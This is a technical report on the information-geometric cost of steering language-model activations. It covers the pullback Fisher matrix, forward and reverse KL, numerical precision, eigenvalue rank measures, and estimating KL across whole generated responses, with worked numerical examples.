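G, the pullback Fisher matrix, expresses the cost in terms of the activation, so one can compare directions at the layer where the intervention happens. In GPT-2 Small, G is a 768 × 768 matrix.

Suppose an activation has two entries. Raising the first by 1 changes the logits by (−1, 1, 0), and raising the second by 1 changes them by (0, −1, 1). The diagonal entries of G are then 0.65 and 0.29, and both off-diagonal entries are −0.25.

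| Direction v | Logit change Jv | Quadratic cost c |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.65 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 0.29 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.44 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) | 1.44 |

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but the quadratic cost of (1, −1) is more than three times that of (1, 1). The two entries' effects on the second token's logit cancel in (1, 1) and add up in (1, −1), so the cost of a combination can't be predicted from the costs of its separate entries alone.

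Papers differ in how they divide this calculation between the Jacobian and the Fisher matrix. Wang and colleagues take the Jacobian only as far as the final vector before the unembedding matrix and absorb that matrix into the Fisher matrix, which gives the same G. They also show that one can build G backwards through the model, layer by layer. If B is the Jacobian of a layer and G′ is the pullback matrix after it, the pullback matrix before it is BᵀG′B.

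Both p and J depend on the text and the position, so c does too. The cost for a set of reference prompts is the average of the individual costs. If the same v applies everywhere, averaging the matrices and then computing the cost once gives the same answer.

### Why the network's own curvature drops out

The remaining layers are not linear, so αJv is only the first-order term of the logit change. The second-order term is ½α²s, where s is the second derivative of the logits in the direction v. This term does not affect c, because the KL divergence has zero gradient at zero logit change, so the term contributes to the divergence only at order α³ and above.

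It doesn't, because of how the chain rule combines the derivatives. Write z′ and z″ for the first and second derivatives of the logits with respect to α, and ∇D and ∇²D for the first and second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to the logits. Then

D″ = z′ᵀ(∇²D)z′ + ∇D·z″

The network's curvature, z″, appears only in the last term, multiplied by ∇D. For forward KL, ∇D is q − p. At α = 0 the two distributions are equal, so the term is zero regardless of the curvature. The curvature first affects the KL divergence at third order, where it contributes ½(Jv)ᵀFs α³.

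For example, suppose later layers raise the second token's logit by α + α² instead of α. The table shows the exact KL divergence divided by α², which should approach ½c = 0.325 in both cases as α approaches 0.

| α | Second logit rises by α | Second logit rises by α + α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3349 | 0.3674 |
| 0.01 | 0.3260 | 0.3290 |
| 0.001 | 0.3251 | 0.3254 |

The curved network reaches the same limit, but more slowly. A strongly curved network can therefore have the same c as a nearly linear one, even though ½cα² is accurate over a much smaller range of strengths for the curved network.

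This cancellation depends on the slope of KL being zero at α = 0. The probability of a particular token usually has a nonzero slope there, so its second derivative includes the network's curvature.

### Forward and reverse KL have the same cost

The choice between forward and reverse KL makes no difference to c. To see why, imagine applying the logit change δ gradually, with t as the fraction applied so far. Let Varₜ(δ) be the variance of δ under the probabilities at that point. Both divergences are then exact weighted integrals of this variance:

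KL(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Varₜ(δ) dt

KL(q‖p) = ∫₀¹ t Varₜ(δ) dt

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses the reverse version in its proof, and the forward version follows from the formula for KL in terms of A. The weights 1 − t and t each integrate to ½ from t = 0 to t = 1. For a weak intervention, the variance hardly changes over this range, so both divergences are close to ½cα², half the variance at t = 0.

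Forward KL gives more weight to the variance near the start, and reverse KL to the variance near the end. In the example at α = 1, the variance rises from 0.65 at the start to 0.87 halfway along, then falls to 0.79 at the end. Because the variance is higher near the end, reverse KL is larger, at 0.422 nats compared with 0.396 for forward KL. The two first differ in the cubic term, which is 0.1α³ for forward KL and 0.2α³ for reverse KL.

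Researchers can therefore switch between forward and reverse KL without changing the quadratic approximation. For example, Zhou and colleagues define the total cost of steering with reverse KL, then prove the formula for c with forward KL.

### Directions that cost nothing

Adding the same number to every logit has no cost, because a constant has no variance. Correspondingly, each row of F sums to zero. An intervention at an inner layer therefore has c = 0 if all entries of Jv are equal, including when they are all zero.

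The vector of equal entries in GPT-2 is one such case. Wang and colleagues show that it passes through each block unchanged. Only the final normalization, just before the unembedding matrix, removes it.

Normalization also removes changes in the overall scale of the vector it receives (after subtracting the mean), so the next block barely responds when an activation is stretched slightly. But that block adds its output to the stream, which usually then points in a different direction. The vector added by the stretch no longer just rescales the stream, so later normalizations do not remove it completely.

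A quadratic cost of zero doesn't guarantee that the KL divergence stays zero as the intervention gets stronger. If Jv = 0 but the second derivative s is not constant across tokens, the leading term of the KL divergence is ⅛α⁴sᵀFs. This term is tiny for small α but grows sixteenfold each time α doubles. Wang and colleagues caution that the quadratic model gives no guarantee about such directions beyond second order, and their method avoids moving along them.

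### What "Fisher information" refers to

Fisher information measures how much a sample reveals about an unknown parameter. It belongs to a family of probability distributions, one for each value of the parameter. Here the parameter is α, and the family consists of the model's next-token probabilities at every strength. The Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the log probabilities change with α:

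I(α) = Σᵢ pᵢ(α) (d log pᵢ(α) / dα)²

At α = 0, the rate for each token is its logit change minus the average logit change. In the example, the rates are −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.65 under p, which equals c, so c is the Fisher information of this family at α = 0.

c therefore also limits how precisely α can be estimated from the model's output. Suppose an observer estimates α, which is close to zero, from n tokens sampled independently after the same text. The Cramér-Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate can have a standard error below 1/√(nc), so the effect of a direction with a larger c is easier to detect. With 100 tokens and c = 0.65, the limit is 0.124, and strengths much smaller than that would be hard to tell from no intervention.

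F and G are also Fisher information matrices, but for different families of distributions. The parameters are the logits for F and the entries of the activation for G. In a paper, "the Fisher information" of a model could refer to any of these matrices or to the one over the model's weights.

However complicated the network is, its output probabilities at different values of α form a parametric family, and c is that family's Fisher information at α = 0. The same is true of an average over reference prompts, if each observation consists of a randomly chosen prompt and the token that follows it. Zhou and colleagues rightly warn that calling c "Fisher information" without specifying the family would misuse the term, but their claim that c is not the Fisher information of a parametric family in the standard sense is too strong.

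### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix over weights

The matrix G also appears in optimization, where it is called the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. Training reduces a language model's loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the token that actually comes next. If that token is y, the loss is A(z) − z_y. Since z_y is linear in the logits, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is F for every y.

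The second derivative with respect to an activation is the sum of JᵀFJ and a second term, which multiplies the curvature of the remaining layers by the slope of the loss. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only JᵀFJ, so it equals G, as Wang and colleagues show.

Dropping the second part is exact for KL divergence at α = 0, but it is an approximation for the training loss, because that loss normally has a nonzero slope. The second part also averages to zero if the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities.

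Some software instead estimates a Fisher matrix from the tokens in a dataset, which gives a different quantity, usually called the empirical Fisher. In the example, if the second token comes next in the text, its squared rate is 2.25, more than three times the correct average of 0.65. Averaging over more text corrects the estimate only if tokens occur in the text as often as the model predicts.

The ordinary Fisher matrix in machine learning takes the weights as its parameters. Its formula is the same, except that the Jacobian contains derivatives with respect to the weights and the result is averaged over many inputs. It is also much larger, with one row and one column for each of the roughly 124 million weights in GPT-2 Small. This matrix gives the quadratic cost of an intervention that adds αΔW to the weights, just as G does for a steering vector.

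The two matrices overlap for the bias, a learned constant vector that each block of GPT-2 adds to its output as its last step. Adding αv to this bias has exactly the same effect as adding αv to the residual stream after the block at every position. The part of the matrix for the weights that corresponds to this bias therefore gives the quadratic cost of a steering vector applied at every position.

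### Where the Fisher metric came from

Ronald Fisher developed his measure of information in the 1920s to describe how precisely data can determine a parameter. In 1945, C. R. Rao used it to define distances between probability distributions. In 1951, Kullback and Leibler showed how their divergence relates to Fisher's information for nearby distributions.

Suppose the third token in the example has two spellings, and the intervention never changes the proportion between them. Recording which spelling appeared then gives no more information about α, so a measure of change should be the same with or without that detail. Nikolai Chentsov later proved that the Fisher metric is, apart from a constant factor, the only smooth local measure of squared distance that is unaffected by every loss of irrelevant detail of this kind. The sum of squared changes in probability lacks this property. A change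 of 0.4 in one token contributes 0.16 to the sum, but splitting it into two changes of 0.2 contributes only 0.08.

The theorem helps explain why several divergences agree up to a constant factor for weak interventions. Jensen-Shannon divergence, for example, is about a quarter of KL because it compares each distribution with their midpoint. Each comparison covers half the distance, which divides the quadratic cost by four. Total variation is an exception because it grows in proportion to α instead of α².

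Chentsov's result treats tokens as interchangeable labels, even though one token may start a harmless answer and another a dangerous one. It therefore doesn't establish that c is the right measure for a particular purpose.

Shun-ichi Amari brought the metric into neural network training with his natural gradient, described in a 1998 paper. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of distance. The natural gradient instead measures that distance by the effect on the output distribution, using the Fisher matrix over weights. The recent work on steering applies the same idea to activations. Park and colleagues study the final vector before the softmax, and Wang and colleagues use the Jacobian to extend the metric to earlier layers.

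### All-or-nothing interventions

Some interventions, such as replacing an activation with zeros or storing the weights in four bits, have no strength that can be reduced towards zero. For these, the simplest option is to run the original and changed models on the same text and calculate the exact KL divergence between their output distributions. This is enough if the only question is how much the complete intervention changes the output.

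Alternatively, one can interpolate as described earlier, with v as the full change to the activation or weights, so that α = 1 is the complete intervention. The quadratic estimate for the whole intervention is then ½c, with c calculated as usual. This estimate can help show which layer or direction contributes most, but α = 1 may be far outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

The result also depends on the path between the two output distributions. Park and colleagues compare two paths. One is a straight line in the final vector, and so also in the logits. The other mixes the probabilities directly, which is equivalent to using the changed model for a random fraction α of predictions.

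The two paths can pass through quite different outputs. In one test, Park and colleagues interpolated between a context that favoured "Paris" as the next word and one that favoured "Berlin". Halfway along the straight line, both cities had become less likely, while words that suited either context, such as "the", had become more likely. The mixture kept both cities likely. They also prove that points on the straight line minimize a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences to the two endpoints, while the mixture minimizes a weighted sum of forward ones.

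The quadratic cost also depends on the path. In the three-token example, a straight line in the logits from p to the probabilities at α = 1 has c = 0.65, which predicts a KL divergence of 0.325 nats at the end. Mixing the probabilities gives c = 1.06 and predicts 0.530 nats. Both paths end at the same distribution, where the exact KL divergence is 0.396 nats. A quadratic cost for an all-or-nothing intervention therefore means little unless the researcher states the path, and the researcher should also report the exact KL divergence.

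## Computing the quadratic cost in a real model

The computation required for the quadratic cost depends on how many directions a researcher wants to study. Computing the cost for a single steering vector takes two or three runs of the model. Finding the directions that affect the output most takes a few hundred runs, and computing the complete matrix G takes thousands.

| Result | Method | Extra passes for each text and position |
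|---|---|---|
| Approximate c for one direction | KL at strengths α and −α | 2 forward |
| Accurate c for one direction | Variance of Jv | 1 or 2 forward |
| The 50 most sensitive directions | Randomized decomposition | 280 forward, 140 backward |
| All of G, for 4,096 activation entries | One product Jv per entry | 8,192 forward |

These passes can start at the layer of the intervention, because earlier activations do not change. The last two rows assume finite differences, which need two forward passes for every product Jv.

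### Measuring KL at a small strength

The easiest method is to run the model at a small strength α, measure the KL divergence and calculate 2KL/α². It needs no derivatives, so it works with any software that can apply the intervention and return the logits.

In the three-token example at α = 1, the KL divergence is 0.396 nats and the estimate is 0.79, well above the true value of 0.65. Most of the error comes from the cubic term, which changes sign with α. At α = −1, the KL divergence is 0.231 nats and the estimate is 0.46. Averaging the two estimates cancels the cubic term and gives 0.63.

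| α | 2KL/α² | Average over α and −α | 2KL/α² with logits in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.627 | 0.795 |
| 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.691 |
| 0.01 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.606 |
| 0.001 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 2.440 |
| 0.0001 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0 |

Averaging also removes the cubic error from the network's own curvature. If the second logit rises by α + α² instead of α, the one-sided estimate at α = 0.1 is 0.735, but the two-sided estimate is 0.655.

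### Rounding errors

A smaller α reduces the cubic error but makes the KL divergence harder to compute. At α = 0.001, the divergence in the example is only 0.0000003 nats. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. The last column of the table shows the estimates when the logits are in bfloat16 and the rest of the calculation is exact.

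At α = 0.001, the change in the first logit is lost to rounding, while the second logit changes by 0.0039, almost four times the correct amount. The estimate is therefore nearly four times too high. At α = 0.0001 neither logit changes, so the estimate is zero. Larger logits make this worse, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Converting the finished logits to a more precise format doesn't restore the lost digits, so the layers after the intervention have to run at higher precision.

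Even then, the KL sum loses accuracy because its positive and negative terms shrink in proportion to α and nearly cancel, leaving a total proportional to α². At α = 0.001, the total is about a thousandth of the largest term, so a small relative error in that term becomes about a thousand times larger in the total.

Halving α several times is a practical check. The two-sided estimate should become nearly constant over a range of α, then scatter as rounding errors dominate. Any α in the stable range will do.

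### Taking the variance of the logit change

The same two runs give a better estimate if the researcher subtracts their logits first. The difference between the logits at α and −α, divided by 2α, approximates Jv, the rate at which the intervention changes the logits. The variance of Jv under the original probabilities is c. In the example, the estimate is 0.65 at any α because the logits change linearly. Rounding also affects this estimate less, because the difference between the logits shrinks only in proportion to α.

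Automatic differentiation, which most machine-learning libraries provide, can calculate Jv without a step size. Forward mode computes each activation and its derivative together in a single pass through the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues used finite differences on their 8-billion-parameter models because forward mode did not work with the fast attention and normalization routines that such models rely on.

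Their step size was 0.0001, small enough that rounding error could matter. If a vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, the step moves each entry by about 0.0000016. In bfloat16, an entry near 1 would not change at all. In 32-bit precision, the step is only about 13 times the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1. Wang and colleagues report that their finite differences gave the same results when repeated, but this does not rule out rounding errors, which would also repeat. Checking a few directions against a larger step or automatic differentiation would be a better test of accuracy.

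The calculation is simpler when the intervention adds v to the final vector, just before the unembedding matrix W. The logits then change by exactly Wv, so no pass through the model is needed. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses this case and compares the computation required with and without building the Fisher matrix. With V tokens in the vocabulary and d entries in the vector, multiplying v by the Fisher matrix without building it takes a number of operations proportional to Vd. Building the matrix first takes a number proportional to Vd², which is 4,096 times as many when d is 4,096.

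### Finding the most sensitive directions

The output is most sensitive to changes along the leading eigenvectors of G, and testing directions one at a time won't reveal them. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Each eigenvalue of G measures the output's sensitivity along its eigenvector, and equals the quadratic cost when the eigenvector has length 1.

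One can find the leading eigenvectors by multiplying vectors by G, which takes three steps:

1. A forward step calculates the logit change u = Jv.
2. Subtracting the average of u under p, then multiplying each entry by its token's probability, gives Fu.
3. A backward pass calculates Jᵀ(Fu), as the gradient of the dot product between the logits and a fixed copy of Fu.

For the two-entry activation from the previous section, with v = (1, 0), the first step gives (−1, 1, 0) and the second gives (−0.35, 0.30, 0.05). The third gives (0.65, −0.25), the first column of G.

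Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by G turns it towards the most sensitive direction, because G stretches that direction most. Starting from (1, 1), three multiplications and a rescaling to length 1 give (0.90, −0.43). The leading eigenvector is (0.89, −0.46), with c = 0.78. The perpendicular direction has the lowest c, 0.16.

Wang and colleagues used a randomized method that does this for many directions at once. To find 50 directions, they multiplied 70 random vectors by G and built perpendicular directions from the results. They then multiplied each of these directions by G and used the products to form a 70 × 70 matrix, which is small enough to solve directly. The extra 20 vectors reduce the chance of missing an important direction.

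This takes 140 products with G, each requiring two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper's total of roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents seems to leave out the backward passes.

### Why computing all of G is impractical

For Llama-3-8B, G is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that needs only about 67 megabytes of storage in 32-bit precision. But computing it requires finding how each activation entry affects the output, which takes 4,096 products Jv, or 8,192 forward passes with finite differences.

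This is slow but feasible for a single text and position. Wang and colleagues, however, needed an up-to-date matrix at each of 30 steps for hundreds of texts, which at full precision would have taken about 250,000 passes per text. They instead calculated the 50 directions once per text, then updated only the part that depends on the output probabilities.

The reported computing times, which cover whole steering experiments, show the saving. The experiments on GPT-2 Small, which calculated G exactly at every step, took 31.4 GPU-hours for 600 cases, or about three minutes each. Llama-3-8B has around 65 times as many weights, but its experiments took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or about a minute and a half each.

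### Leaving out unlikely tokens

Wang and colleagues also cut the vocabulary to the 5,000 most likely tokens for GPT-2 Small and the 1,000 most likely for the larger models, then rescaled those tokens' probabilities to add up to one.

Dropping tokens can make the computed cost too high or too low. If the third token is dropped from the example and the rest are renormalized, the probabilities become (0.778, 0.222). The cost of the shift (−1, 1, 0) then rises from 0.65 to 0.69, while that of (0, −1, 1) falls from 0.29 to 0.17. The cost of (0, 0, 1), which changes only the third token's logit, falls from 0.09 to 0.

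The size of the error depends on both the probability left out and how differently the intervention treats those tokens. Let m be their combined probability. The full variance is

c = (1 − m)c_kept + m·c_dropped + m(1 − m)g²

where c_kept and c_dropped are the variances within the two groups and g is the gap between their average logit changes. If the dropped tokens have a combined probability of only 1%, but their logits rise by 5 more than the others per unit of strength, the last term alone contributes 0.25.

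Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of G stayed stable when they changed the number of tokens kept. This is reassuring for the leading directions, but less so for an intervention designed to promote unlikely tokens. For a single steering vector, there is little reason to risk leaving tokens out, because calculating all the logits adds only a small amount of computation to running the model.

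### Averaging over prompts

The cost for a set of reference prompts is the average of c or KL calculated separately at each position. Averaging the logits first can make the result far too low or far too high.

Suppose an intervention shifts the logits by (−1, 1, 0) on one prompt and (1, −1, 0) on another, with the same original probabilities. The quadratic cost is 0.65 on both prompts, but the average shift is zero, so the averaged logits show no change.

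The opposite error occurs if, for example, the original probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on one prompt and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) on the other, and the shift is (−1, 1, 0) on both. Each prompt has a cost of only 0.049, because one token has nearly all the probability. The averaged logits split nearly all the probability equally between the first two tokens, which gives a cost of 0.95.

Averaging the probabilities first is safer but still usually gives too small a value. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between the averages can't exceed the average of the divergences.

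The sample also has to be large enough to include the rare positions where the model gives several tokens substantial probability. If 1% of positions account for nearly all of the quadratic cost, a random sample of 100 positions has a 37% chance of missing all of them.

### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher from the previous section is easy to compute because training software already calculates the gradient of −log p for the token that comes next in the text. In the example, the correct average is 0.65, but squaring the rate for that token alone gives 0.25 if it is the first or third token and 2.25 if it is the second.

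If the three tokens actually occurred 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the empirical Fisher would give 1.05 even with unlimited text. The error is largest when a confident model is wrong, and the empirical Fisher then measures how badly the model predicted the text. With probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the true cost is 0.049, but the empirical Fisher is 3.88 when the second token comes next, 79 times as much.

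Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, criticise the use of this shortcut in optimization. They show that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, which is what c is meant to measure. They argue that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher matrix are unlikely to hold in practice, and they find that using it has harmful effects even on simple problems. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as a considerably less useful measure of curvature than the true Fisher.

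The squared gradient is correct on average if the next token is drawn at random from the model's own probabilities instead of taken from the text. A single backward pass then gives a noisy estimate for every direction at once. In the example, reducing the standard error to a tenth of c takes about 150 draws. The gradients must be squared before they are averaged, because their average under the model's own probabilities is zero.

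Anyone who already has Jv can avoid this noise by calculating the variance exactly, as described above.

### How many directions affect the output

Measurements of G show that the output is sensitive to relatively few directions. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of G fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The number of sensitive directions depends on the definition, and the main papers use different ones.

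Shafran and Geva use the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of G. Wang and colleagues divide each eigenvalue by the total to get a share s, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ s log s). If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both definitions give ten. When the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the participation ratio is lower because squaring gives more weight to the largest ones. The small matrix in the example, with eigenvalues 0.78 and 0.16, has a participation ratio of 1.40 and an entropy-based rank of 1.58.

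The difference is much greater when the matrix has a long tail of small eigenvalues. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) studied the Fisher matrix for the final vector, in standardised coordinates. Its eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between ranks 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If all 768 eigenvalues of a matrix followed this rule exactly, its participation ratio would be 32 and its entropy-based rank 152.

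Wang and colleagues' median results over 100 texts come close to this in the later layers of GPT-2 Small. The participation ratios in the table are derived from their other figures.

| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Entropy-based rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 33 |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 30 |

The two definitions even disagree about whether layer 9 or layer 11 has more directions that matter.

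Wang and colleagues also compared G with the closest uniform metric, which gives every direction the same sensitivity. The difference was more than 97% of the size of G at every layer. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the ratio equals √(1 − r/d), where r is the participation ratio and d is the number of dimensions. If a tenth of the directions were equally sensitive and the others had no effect, the ratio would still be 95%.

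Shafran and Geva measured larger models at five depths and found median participation ratios of 24.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.1 for Mistral-7B and 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B, or around 1% of the dimensions. As in GPT-2 Small, fewer directions mattered in early layers (ratios of 8 to 13) than in late ones (37 to 97).

Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are much lower, between 3 and 6, even though their definition never gives a lower number than the participation ratio. One likely reason is that they kept only 50 directions. If 4,096 eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping only the first 50 would cut the entropy-based rank from 431 to 24. Because the cutoff itself can lower the measured rank, the fact that 50 is comfortably above that rank doesn't show that 50 directions are enough.

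The choice of texts probably matters too. Wang and colleagues used only positions where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of particular verbs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, only a few differences between logits have much effect on the output.

Picozzi uses a third definition, a soft count that sums λ/(λ + τ) over the eigenvalues λ for a chosen threshold τ. Eigenvalues far above the threshold count as almost one, and eigenvalues far below it count as almost zero. In the two-entry example, the count is 1.50 for τ = 0.1 and 1.93 for τ = 0.01, so it means little unless the threshold is also given.

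Some of these summaries take little compute. The participation ratio needs only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. Both can be estimated from a modest number of products Gv, where each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, because the average of vᵀGv equals the first sum and the average squared length of Gv equals the second. For the final vector, Picozzi predicts the eigenvalues by multiplying each token's probability by the squared distance of its output vector from the average, then sorting the results. In nine models, the predictions for ranks 8 to 32 were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

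The smallest computed eigenvalues are the least reliable. Wang and colleagues report condition numbers of 49 to 95 million for GPT-2 Small. But adding the same number to every activation entry has no effect on that model's output, so the smallest eigenvalue should be exactly zero and the condition number infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are around a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue, which is large enough to hide the true values of the smallest ones.

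### How sensitive steering directions are

Shafran and Geva also compared the directions that researchers use for steering. For each of 50 concepts, they calculated the difference between the average activations on text that expressed the concept and on text that did not. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights form a direction, to tell the two kinds of text apart. They scaled all directions to the same length and compared them with 16 random ones.

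The difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more capacity than the random directions, and the probes had 37.6% more. Capacity is the square root of the quadratic cost c, so the gaps in KL are larger. The difference-in-means directions have about 3.6 times the quadratic cost of the random directions, and the probes have about 1.9 times. These ratios are approximate because Shafran and Geva summed capacity over nine output positions.

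We should therefore expect a steering vector to change the output more than a random vector of the same length, even if the concept it represents has nothing to do with the difference. Shafran and Geva sampled their random directions uniformly from the whole space. Lee and Heimersheim found GPT-2 rather insensitive to directions of this kind, so random directions with the same covariance as real activations might narrow the gap.

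Even difference-in-means directions are far less sensitive than the most sensitive ones. The average quadratic cost of a random unit direction is the average eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue is at least d/r times that, where d is the number of dimensions and r is the participation ratio. For Llama, d is 4,096 and the median r is 47.2, so the most sensitive direction has at least about 87 times the average quadratic cost.

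## Measuring a whole response rather than one token

A language model writes a response one token at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. A small change to one prediction can therefore change the rest of the response. To measure the effect on the whole response, we can treat each complete response as a single outcome and take the KL divergence between the original and modified models' distributions over all possible responses. There are infinitely many possible responses, but the chain rule splits the divergence into a sum of per-token terms.

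### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log p − log q for the response is the sum of log p − log q over its tokens. KL(p‖q) is the average of that sum over responses sampled from p.

Now take a single position t and hold the preceding tokens (the prefix) fixed. Averaging log p − log q over the tokens that p might write next gives the ordinary next-token KL at that prefix, KLₜ. Averaging again over the prefixes that p writes, and adding up the positions, gives

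KL(p‖q) = Σₜ E_p[KLₜ]

The model listed first in the KL divergence generates the prefixes. Reverse KL therefore differs from forward KL in two ways. It reverses the KL at each position, and it averages over prefixes written by the changed model rather than the original.

Suppose a response has two tokens and the intervention is at α = 1. The first token is one of the three in the running example, here called A, B and C. After B, the original model writes "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25%, and the changed model swaps these probabilities. After A or C, the two models give the same probabilities for the second token. The KL at the second position is therefore 0.549 nats after B, in either direction, and zero after A or C.

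The forward KL for the response is 0.396 + 0.2 × 0.549 = 0.506 nats. The reverse KL is 0.422 + 0.603 × 0.549 = 0.753 nats. Most of the gap arises because the changed model writes B three times as often as the original, so the 0.549 nats of divergence after B get three times the weight.

When responses vary in length, the marker that ends a response also counts as a token. If the original model stops at some point with probability 90% and the changed model with probability 10%, that position contributes 1.76 nats. Software that leaves out the end marker would omit this contribution, even if the changed model's responses now continue for pages.

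### Sums and means

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token response, which makes the two models' responses easy to tell apart for anyone who can look up both models' probabilities. For a response from the original model, those probabilities give log-odds that average 20 in the original's favour, or about 485 million to one. A consistent change of style could produce a divergence this large without harming the content.

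Anyone publishing a KL figure should therefore state whether it is a sum or a mean over tokens, and how long the responses were. In one test, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* reports a summed KL of 47.5 nats for its own steering method. The responses had at most 512 tokens, so the mean was at least 0.093 nats per token, and higher if many responses stopped early.

"The mean per token" can refer to two numbers. If one response has 10 tokens and a total of 5 nats, and another has 990 tokens and a total of 9.9 nats, dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.015. Computing a mean for each response and averaging the two gives 0.255, because the short response counts as much as the long one.

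### Whose text to score

There are three common sources for the prefixes, and they can give quite different results for the same intervention.

| Source of the text | What the sum measures | Value in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text that begins with A | Forward KL along that text only | 0.396 |
| The original model | Forward KL between responses | 0.506 |
| The changed model | Reverse KL between responses | 0.753 |

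Measuring on fixed text, such as a Wikipedia article or a set of written answers, takes the least compute because neither model has to generate anything. Both models score the same tokens, and every intervention is tested on identical prefixes. But the changed model's predictions never affect the later context, since the next token always comes from the text. In the example, fixed text that begins with A doesn't reveal that the models' predictions differ after B.

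This matters most when an intervention acts early in a response. Suppose it raises the chance of opening with a refusal from 1% to 50%. On a fixed set of 200-token answers that all comply, the first position contributes 0.637 nats. If the two models' predictions are identical after that, the mean is 0.003 nats per token. Most people would call that negligible, although half of the changed model's responses are now refusals. The mean also leaves out any change in how refusals are worded, because the set contains none.

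Switching to sampled text solves only part of this problem. If both models would continue a refusal in the same way, the forward KL for the whole response is also 0.637 nats. By the chain rule, a fork in the text adds to the KL only at the token where it happens, not at the different words that follow. KL by position is worth checking as well as the total, because a spike at the start can matter more than the same amount spread over the response.

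Text sampled from the original model shows how the changed model behaves after prefixes that the original tends to write, so it can miss problems that arise only in the changed model's own text. For example, steering might cause endless repetition after a phrase that the original almost never writes, and the sample would contain almost no prefixes with that phrase.

Text sampled from the changed model does contain them, but it rarely includes the responses that the intervention has suppressed. Repetition can also make the figure misleadingly low. Once a sentence has appeared five times, both models may confidently predict a sixth, so the KL at those positions is small. Each intervention also needs its own generated text at every strength, so sampling may account for some of the difference between two results.

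Some measurements mix these options. The 47.5 nats above is a sum of reverse KLs on text from the original model, so it isn't the KL between the two models' responses in either direction, as stated in the paper. The same mixture gives about 0.53 nats in the example. It is practical because the same responses can be reused for every intervention.

### Estimating KL from sampled responses

The simplest estimate samples a response from p and computes log p − log q for the whole response. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but any one value can be far off. In the two-token example, the values range from −2.20 to 0.90 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.74 around the true KL of 0.506 nats. The estimate is negative for 30% of responses, even though the true KL can't be negative.

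*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes and analyses a better way to use the same response. The method computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of the log-ratio for the sampled token alone, and sums the results. Only the prefixes are still random. The paper proves that this estimate is also unbiased and that its variance is never higher. The estimate can't be negative, because no term in the sum is. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.74 to 0.22.

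The extra computation is minor, because sampling and scoring the response already produce both models' full next-token probabilities.

Amini and colleagues tried the estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. For each of 512 short prompts, they drew 4,000 responses from the trained model, so they measured what this report calls reverse KL.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
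|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the sampled response | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Log-ratio with a common correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

Cutting the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 has about the same effect as doubling the number of responses. This helps, but much less than the improvement in the toy example. These standard deviations look small because they seem to describe an average over all 512 prompts. If so, the log-ratio for one response to one prompt would typically be off by around 3.6 nats, more than half the quantity it estimates.

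The correction in the last row, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, is popular in reinforcement learning software. It divides the other model's probability for the response by that of the model that wrote it, subtracts one, and adds the result to the estimate. This keeps every estimate at or above zero, and the added term averages to zero in theory. But the ratio is very large for the rare response that is much more likely under the other model. Here those responses were negative reviews, which the trained model had almost stopped writing. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. A sample with too few of those rare responses would also make the average too low.

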